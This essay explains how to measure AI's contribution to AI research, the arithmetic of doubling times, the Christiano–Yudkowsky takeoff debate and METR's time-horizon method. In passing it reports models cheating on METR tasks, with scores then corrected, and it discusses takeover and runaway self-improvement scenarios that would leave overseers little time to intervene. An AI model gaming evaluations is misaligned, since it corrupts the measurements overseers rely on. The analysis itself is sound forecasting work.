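# How Fast AI Tools Become Useful for AI Research, and How Their Contribution Scales with Compute

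## What it means for AI tools to become twice as useful

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write and test code, generate training data and grade the outputs of other models, while people still set most of the research directions. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted as far back as 1964 that the first machine smarter than a person would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) mentions that prediction in its account of a 2025 expert workshop on automating AI research. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

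At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI came to write most of the code within about three years. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they handed whole files to agents, which are models that can act on a computer by themselves, such as by editing files and running programs. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged.

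It is an open question whether AI's contribution to research takes a year, a month or a week to double. Answering it requires a measure of usefulness, and existing measures give very different numbers for the same workplace.

### The work and its inputs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose among them. They then design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. Next they run the experiments, watching the large ones for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Toner and colleagues divide much the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing time, while research engineers write the code, fix the bugs and build the simulated environments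 in which models train.

Of these stages, AI helps most with engineering, and Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose its own goals. A tool can therefore greatly speed up one part of the job and leave another almost as slow as before.

AI research requires people, AI systems and compute, the field's word for computation. Companies use training compute to make models, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run existing models for customers or their own researchers. The same chips can often do all three, so a company that runs more AI systems as researchers on a fixed number of chips has less compute left for the experiments those systems propose.

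People, AI systems and experiment compute together produce better algorithms. Training compute has a separate effect, because a larger training run improves a model even if the algorithms don't change. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs.

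### Three rates that come apart

AI models' test scores, their usefulness to a person at work, and their effect on the pace of research increase at different rates. Commentators often treat a figure for one of these rates as if it applied to all three.

Test results and usefulness can diverge widely, as they did in the first months of 2026. A common test result is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

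Engineers' gains grew more slowly than the leading test score. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written at the start of April, estimates that at the start of the year AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.4 times faster would have, and that this figure had risen to 1.6 by April. The gain over working without AI thus grew by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, while the test score doubled. AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without the tools.

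These are one observer's best guesses, given mostly without argument, and they are now eight months old, but the reasons for the gaps do not depend on the exact figures. Models do better on tasks that are easy to check than on a random sample of a company's engineering work. Engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs, which do not depend on how fast engineers work.

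Usefulness can also rise while the model stays the same. *My picture of the present in AI* says the rise to 1.6 came from better tooling, changed workflows and wider use of the tools among staff, as well as from more capable models.

### Speed, value and the pace of research

Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI tools than without them. People change what they work on once they have the tools, so METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares how long a person's pre-AI workload takes without AI and with it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work the person has chosen to do since AI arrived. Uplift in value compares the value of what the person produces in the same amount of time with and without AI.

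METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't speed up document writing. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

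- The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 per cent.
- The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes eight with it, an uplift of 50 per cent.
- The uplift in value lies between these. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41 per cent.

The order holds generally for people who divide their time well and judge correctly where AI helps them. The three figures move further apart as the tools improve. When METR assumes that pull requests become five times faster instead of twice as fast, the figures become 67 per cent for old tasks, 124 per cent for value and 200 per cent for new tasks.

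The extreme case is what METR's staff call a "Cadillac task", which a person takes on only because AI has made it quick. A researcher might spend an hour building an elaborate data dashboard that would once have taken a week. The speedup is enormous, but the project barely advances. METR's earlier analysis of coding transcripts also points to a selection effect, because people use AI on tasks where they expect it to help and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. For these reasons, answers about speed run higher than answers about value, as METR also found when it surveyed technical workers in early 2026.

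For a whole company, the most careful measure of labour is the serial labour speedup, which is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. As Redwood Research describes it, a company with a speedup of four would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving every technical employee four hours for each hour on the clock, including time for meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less. The speedup also differs from the share of work that AI does. If AI writes 90 per cent of the code, staff are not ten times as productive, because they still have to decide what to build, explain it and check it.

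The research speed multiplier is the pace of AI progress with AI help, divided by the pace the same organisation would have without it. Nobody can observe the second pace directly. Comparing the current pace with last year's is easier, but the difference also reflects new staff, new chips and other changes.

How useful AI tools appear depends heavily on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per person per day as in its early years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, assumed that staff had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. Under those assumptions, a standard economic model gives a serial labour speedup of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI-written code may be wordier or less valuable than the code it replaced.

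A speedup of 2.8 would make research on algorithms about 1.77 times as fast, according to a Redwood Research formula that accounts for limited experiment compute. Redwood estimates that algorithms make up only about two thirds of progress, which lowers the research speed multiplier to roughly 1.5. A company can therefore produce eight times as much code in a quarter while its research speed multiplier is 1.5.

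The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an even sharper contrast by October. Anthropic staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR gathered both figures in an investigation at the company, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that it treated the self-reports as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

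### Counting in doublings

The AI contribution is the research speed multiplier minus one. At a multiplier of 1.2, AI adds 20 per cent to the pace of progress, so the contribution is 0.2.

AI tools become twice as useful when their contribution to the pace of research doubles. This contribution is the multiplier on research pace minus one, so it is zero when AI doesn't help at all. Tools that once added 1 per cent to the pace of research and now add 2 per cent have become twice as useful, even though the multiplier has only risen from 1.01 to 1.02. If the multiplier itself doubles, from 1.01 to 2.02, the contribution grows about a hundredfold. Doubling the multiplier roughly doubles the contribution only when the multiplier is already high. For example, when the multiplier goes from 10 to 20, the contribution goes from 9 to 19.

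If AI adds 1 per cent to the pace of research and this contribution doubles at a steady rate, it reaches 100 per cent, making research twice as fast as it would be unaided, after about 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100 is 6.64). The calendar time needed is therefore about 6.6 times the doubling time.

| | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
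| From 1 to 100 per cent | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 6.6 weeks |
| From 10 to 100 per cent | 3.3 years | 3.3 months | 3.3 weeks |
| From 30 to 100 per cent | 21 months | 7.5 weeks | 12 days |
| Lead over the no-AI schedule on reaching 100 per cent | 17 months | 6 weeks | 10 days |

Half of the doublings happen before the contribution reaches 10 per cent, and a contribution that small is very hard to detect. In its October investigation, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A method this uncertain cannot distinguish a contribution of 10 per cent from none. If reliable detection begins at around 30 per cent, the third row of the table gives the remaining warning time.

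The last row adds up the extra progress that AI has brought by the time research runs at double speed, which is what an outsider could see in the models themselves. With yearly doubling, the models are by then well over a year ahead of where they would have been, and anyone who follows test results has had a long time to notice. With weekly doubling, they are ten days ahead, so their scores would look almost normal even though the pace of research had doubled.

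METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. With yearly doubling, the contribution of AI tools would grow by about 16 per cent during such a study, and the findings would still be current on publication. Companies could repeat their surveys, governments could pass laws, and developers could find faults in one generation of models and correct them in the next. With monthly doubling, the contribution would grow almost sixfold in that time. A company could still react, but few legislatures could. With weekly doubling, a study that began when the contribution was 1 per cent would be little more than half finished when research reached double speed, and only safeguards already in place would be useful.

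Chan and colleagues point out that understanding a new technology and preparing a response already takes years, and that automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review each week. Toner and colleagues similarly argue that researchers, executives, policymakers and the public would have less time to notice a dangerous capability and intervene.

A steady doubling time is a simplification. The doubling time could shorten as better AI systems speed up their own improvement, or lengthen as the easier gains run out. A contribution of 100 per cent also does not mean that AI does all the research, since people may still choose every project.

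### New models and new usefulness

The usefulness of AI tools does not necessarily jump on the day a model is released, even though the public gains access to it all at once. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Kwa thinks Anthropic staff probably had access to Claude Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, before its public launch in February 2026.

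Anthropic's code output roughly shows how a strong new model affects output over time. Lines of code per person were 2.5 times the early level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and 8 times in the quarter after that. Kwa links the jump to 5.8 times to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that staff were using internally. The new model probably caused a sudden increase, but part of the gain came later, and lines of code overstate the change in value.

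AI tools can also contribute to research before they are released. The models behind the self-reports of October 2026 were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. Someone who followed only public launches could not have dated any contribution those models made to the company's research.

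## The argument that usefulness grows over years, and the case for a sudden jump

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated on a blog how quickly AI would become useful, long before anyone could measure it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each new technology giving inventors a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky expected an AI system to improve itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up.

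In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made a new case for a gradual takeoff. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in an online chat, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). They continued the discussion a week later, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

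Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would slowly become more useful in any given field until its output was comparable to that of humans. The time left before takeoff would then depend on how long AI systems took to double their impact, which he expected to take about a year rather than weeks.

### The argument for gradual growth

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one, because the slightly worse one is easier to design and cheaper to train.
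2. Developers try to make AI systems useful, so they will put any feature that greatly increases usefulness into their systems as early as they can, even at some cost in speed or money.
3. A slightly worse system is nearly as useful. It would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owner almost as much military power.
4. Moderate effects will therefore come before very large ones, probably by years rather than months.

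Christiano argued that investors' incentives are part of why AI's usefulness would grow gradually. If a company could raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had a financial incentive to raise half as much for a system that merely transformed the world, because six months of profits from it would have been enormous.

Total research progress can look abrupt even when AI's contribution grows gradually. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, and AI adds 1 unit in the first year and doubles its contribution every year after that. Total progress rises by only 1 per cent between the first and second years. Between the seventh and eighth years, when AI's contribution goes from 64 units to 128, the total rises by 39 per cent. Christiano made this point to Yudkowsky, saying he expected a fairly rapid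 change of pace when AI overtakes people, with no jump in AI itself.

### A test based on world output

Christiano distinguishes gradual from sudden growth by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thinks it will. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. In the 2021 chat, Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4 per cent a year.

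Growth would be extremely fast by modern standards under either outcome of the test. Suppose the annual growth rate doubles each year until it reaches 100 per cent. In the four years before that, growth is about 6, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent, and output multiplies by 2.24, so Christiano's condition holds. If the growth rate triples each year instead, growth in those four years is about 1, 4, 11 and 33 per cent, output rises by only 56 per cent, and the condition fails. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could therefore take the world economy from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling in about five years.

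Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two in one data series, both from around the Agricultural Revolution, a period for which output figures are mostly population estimates. Christiano had believed that such a sharp acceleration would have no precedent, and he accepted the correction. After the 2021 chats he put about 30 per cent on a one-year doubling arriving before a four-year doubling, and 10 to 20 per cent on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

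Yudkowsky argued that no four-year doubling would come first. He expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI system killed everyone.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to the third premise is human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world.

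Christiano anticipated this in 2018. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for building rockets or doing science, so they are bad at both. A trait that is not being selected for can change abruptly while the selected trait changes smoothly. AI developers do select for usefulness (the second premise), so it should improve smoothly.

Yudkowsky replied that the history is still evidence about what designs are possible. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time. If a few genes turned an animal that could handle a chimpanzee's problems into one that could handle nuclear physics, then small changes in design can bring very large gains in generality, whatever the designer was aiming at. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away each exception.

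The 2021 discussion narrowed this disagreement. Christiano thought that the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size and the kinds of change that usually accompany it. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as human ones, and that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than early humans could. If size were enough, one of them should have become intelligent first. Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between brain cells. Christiano added that birds get a lot of intelligence from small brains that need few resources. Most animals never evolved such brains, so evolution plainly doesn't produce every improvement that is physically possible.

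By the end, both men accepted that brains had acquired better algorithms between the dinosaurs and the primates. Yudkowsky also said that his model did not strictly require a major new algorithm after humans and chimpanzees split. In Cotra's summary, Christiano expected the big innovations to come early, while systems are still weak, followed by a long period of scaling and routine improvement.

If Yudkowsky is right about evolution, one modest change in design could turn an AI system that helps with a few research tasks into one that does nearly all of them. Doubling times measured before that change would not predict progress after it. However, the argument works only if the change is simple. A participant in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out that if only complicated changes produce such jumps, there is little reason to expect developers to find one. Developers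 also train AI systems on thousands of kinds of task at once, which gives them many more chances to notice an early, weak form of general ability than evolution had to select for one.

### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky also found the pattern in the history of technology. The year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, used almost entirely known techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength.

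Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's later system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five, which put the system 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano made deductions for faster hardware and inflated ratings, but his best guess was still that the system was about ten years ahead.

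He therefore accepted that a large jump had occurred and attributed it to how few people had been working on Go. When a field moves from individual programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory, progress can jump. But in fields where many teams compete and a lot of money is at stake, someone has usually already taken the easy gains. New inventions also tend to work poorly at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered to the economy, and over those years its makers became more like an industry.

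Christiano considered the atomic bomb the most extreme case that was plausible. Even that project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that already accounted for about 35 per cent of world spending on munitions. AI Impacts found in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that large jumps in an established line of progress are rare, which supports Christiano on the general pattern. But AI Impacts deliberately excluded the moment when a technology first works at all, which is the kind of event Yudkowsky had in mind.

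Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on a field does not mean heavy spending on the design that turns out to matter. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size and backing was building anything like it. A small group at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry could similarly find a route to powerful AI. The industry's smooth trends would then be accurate, but for a different technology from the one that led to powerful AI.

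So far, coding assistants have developed the way Christiano expected. He predicted in 2021 that poor coding assistants would come first, then slightly better ones, and that these tools would greatly speed up coding well before any takeoff. Anthropic's staff went from pasting in snippets in 2023 to merging mostly AI-written code in 2026. An unexpected design could still emerge, but the most heavily funded approach has been useful at every stage, so a new design would have to outdo tools that are already very good.

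### The nuclear pile

In his essay, Christiano extended the first premise to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to a nuclear pile, the simplest kind of reactor. A pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, one initial fission leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, the reaction doubles about every 690 generations for as long as the average stays there. By analogy, an AI system whose improvements each lead to slightly less than one further improvement would look unimpressive, but a slightly better system could set off improvements that keep multiplying. Yudkowsky suggested that the mediocre self-improver might come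 only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

The comparison shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce a sharp change in the eventual result. We can't infer how fast the result arrives from the comparison alone, because that also depends on how far the factor exceeds 1 and how long each generation takes. A neutron generation takes a small fraction of a second, while AI researchers have to run experiments and train models, which can take weeks. With one generation a month and a factor of 1.001, a doubling would take about 58 years. For AI's usefulness to double in a week, the factor would have to rise quickly to well above 1, or the research cycle would have to become much shorter.

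Christiano proposed instead measuring how long an AI system would take to reach runaway self-improvement with no human help. He thought this time was already finite, though uselessly long, for systems that someone could build in principle, and that it might be halving each year. At that rate, the time would fall from two years to two hours in about 13 years. A system that needs two years would therefore exist long before one that needs two hours, and it would itself start the takeoff.

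Cotra identified where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. Both thought that weak systems would never get there alone, so the time needed starts at infinity. Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large one and then keep falling. Nobody could run the experiment in 2021, because people working with AI made faster progress than AI working alone, and Christiano expected that to remain true until late in the process.

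He described the fastest scenario he found plausible, in which AI becomes able to fully replace human researchers after having had little effect on the wider economy. The output of AI systems would double once a year for several years, and would still be doubling only once a year when AI overtook people as the main source of progress. The next doubling would take six months and the one after that three months.

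### Slow adoption

Yudkowsky's last major objection was that regulation and bureaucracy, rather than technology, hold back most economic growth. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI system that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. A self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations is worth very little on existing roads, even though a city built around such cars could profit from them. He concluded that moderately capable AI would have moderate effects at most, and that world output would stay on trend until a system could ignore the rules.

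In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had argued that the delay before people adopt a technology would shrink gradually, because AI of intermediate power would take an intermediate time to spread. He told Yudkowsky that early growth would come from factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, where regulators interfere less than in housing and medicine. Cotra mentioned that Google was already using machine learning to manage work on its own AI chips without anyone stopping it.

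If the objection holds, the world-output test gives little or no warning. The objection is much weaker against the claim that AI's usefulness for AI research grows gradually. A laboratory that builds a better coding model can give it to its own engineers the same day, without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often do use new models internally before release. So AI's contribution to research could double several times while growth in the wider economy hardly changed.

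Christiano named one condition under which slow adoption would cause a sudden jump in research too. He thought a very fast takeoff would be likely if researchers refused to use AI, or could not, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then all began using it at once. Since 2023, laboratories have instead adopted each generation of tools as it became available.

### Part by part, or across a threshold

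In 2022 Christiano restated his view in an exchange of comments with Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both of MIRI. He wrote that improving AI is one of the many kinds of work that people do, so AI should surpass people at it at roughly the same time as it surpasses them at other work. He guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, but said he had made up the range.

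He expected the same unevenness within AI research. Laboratories would automate some parts of a project while people still added value in others, so research would speed up continuously, over years rather than decades. In his view, a multiplication factor above 1 would not be a key threshold, because AI systems would pass it well before takeoff, when their own rate of improvement was still slow compared with what human researchers achieved.

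Christiano cited the development of coding models as support for his view. Yudkowsky had once suggested that AI would be much better at programming than its general intelligence implied, because people have no part of the brain specialised for code. The models that appeared had learned to program with much the same styles and tools as people, and their coding ability seemed on course to reach the human level at about the same time as their other abilities.

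Soares replied that he expected sudden change mainly for reasons other than self-improvement. He argued that natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold, after which a different, much faster process produced most of the gains. He expected similar shocks with AI, and listed several possible thresholds: the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, the point at which a system can improve itself, and others that nobody can foresee. He thought self-improvement might come late, since current AI systems are huge, opaque and therefore hard to redesign. He also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky might have confused the self-improvement threshold with others in the past.

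Bensinger argued that scientific understanding often comes in "click" moments, when many facts fall into place together. Starting a new field or inventing a new technology is a step from nothing to something, and one discovery often makes the next possible. Humans also did not need a separate mental faculty for each science, since the same brain turned out to be capable of astrophysics, biotechnology and economics, which all emerged within a few centuries. Bensinger therefore expected an AI system that could do one science at a human level to be able to do the others, so AI would cross many thresholds at once. The combined effect could be enormous even if no single threshold mattered much.

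The two arguments have different consequences for the doubling time. Soares's thresholds could lie anywhere, including where no measurement gives any sign of them. Bensinger's would bring many sciences within AI's reach at once, but AI research is only one of them, and its pace would jump only if AI suddenly gained an ability whose absence had been holding the research back. That ability might be choosing which questions to pursue, where Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps. If a model closed those gaps within a single generation, AI's contribution could rise much faster than the earlier record would lead us to expect. If models take over the choice of small experiments first and whole research programmes later, Christiano's account would fit better.

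### The forecasts so far

Yudkowsky was reluctant to make predictions about the years before takeoff, because he thought his theory mainly described what happens at the end. Christiano complained that this made the theory hard to test. The argument still produced a few forecasts with dates or amounts, mostly Christiano's.

The clearest disagreement concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In comments on the first chat, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would be capable of a gold-medal performance by the end of 2025. Christiano started below 4 per cent and later moved to 8. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability of Christiano's later figure, but the result is weak evidence for sudden jumps. Epoch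 AI judged in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed.

Christiano also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach annual revenue somewhere below $10 million, which would then double every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, revenue would reach $320 million in 2026. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so the forecast could be right only if coding brought in less than 1 per cent of that. Revenue from coding tools has almost certainly grown much faster than Christiano expected, which suggests that a one-year doubling time was too long.

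His 2022 forecast is the most relevant to research. He expected that when AI was doubling the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median estimate of about $1 trillion. METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled, so one company may have reached the point he described.

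Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The total excludes other developers' sales and depends on accounting methods. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full, and that OpenAI's figure would be considerably higher under the same method.

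Revenue is only a rough guide to the value that Christiano was forecasting, and it probably understates it. Customers buy a product because it is worth more to them than its price, and users of free versions pay nothing. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that competition between developers could keep their earnings far below the value of their products. Technology companies also use AI in their own search engines and advertising systems without selling it separately. On the other hand, some customers pay for trials that achieve nothing, and some sales are to people doing AI research, which the forecast excluded.

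If the value produced is two or three times the revenue, the lower end of Christiano's forecast has come true. His median would require a ratio of nearly ten, which is possible but harder to believe. The comparison is less certain because METR's estimate reflects unreleased models, while the revenue came from earlier ones. If the value really fell short of his forecast, then AI became useful to its own developers sooner, relative to everyone else, than Christiano expected, and anyone relying on economic figures would have had less warning.

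Spending on AI fits Christiano's account better. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a single project costing more than $50 billion would be slight evidence for Christiano's picture of a huge, competitive industry, and that $10 trillion in spending would be strong evidence for it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) expects data-centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, but estimates that it has so far raised US output by only about 0.3 per cent because most of the money is spent on imports.

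The world-output test does not yet favour either side. World output has not doubled in four years or in one, nor has it grown by 10 per cent in a single year, which Christiano thought very likely to happen before any catastrophe. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios, far below the 19 per cent a year needed to double in four years. Even the $1 trillion a year in Christiano's median forecast would be only about 1 per cent of world output, so on his account AI research could run at double speed while the world economy grows at close to its usual rate.

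## How fast measured capability has grown, and why that is not the same as usefulness

Test results show AI progress earlier than economic figures do, because evaluators can test a model within weeks of getting access to it. Forecasters rely mostly on METR's time horizon and the capabilities index, which is a single score fitted statistically to a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before, but neither can be converted directly into hours of work saved.

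### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) showed that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will complete it, and the method is based on this finding. METR said even then that the link to real-world impact was unclear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has four steps.

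1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores.
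3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

For a task of length t, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. It reaches 80 per cent when (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With a β of 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. With a β of one half, it is only a sixteenth.

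A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code may need much less time.

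### Faster doubling on a test that is running out

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and the blog post *METR Time Horizons* now reports a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. The post uses an overall estimate of three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

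The horizon estimates have become very uncertain. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, for which Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

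The intervals are this wide because METR can't locate the top of a model's range without tasks that the model fails. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

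On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

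The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If every human time in the suite were double its true value, every model's true horizon would be half the published one, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

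An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, they finished those tasks faster than a typical expert would, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because it can't rank weak models that all score near zero or strong ones that all score near 100 per cent. An index avoids this problem by linking easy and hard tests through the scores of models tested on both.

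The usual method is item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model i has an ability θ, and each question j has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability that the model answers correctly is

P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. If the discrimination is 1, the chance rises to 73 per cent for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent for a model two units above. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best match all the recorded results. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index by scoring Claude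 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index combines 37 benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own index.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: its general index, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months, then added one more observation to the data and fitted and tested the curves again.

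Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate.

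WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a change.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such problems. Developers began using much more reinforcement learning around the time of the acceleration, and also gave models more inference compute. These two changes could explain the acceleration even if AI tools contributed nothing to the research.

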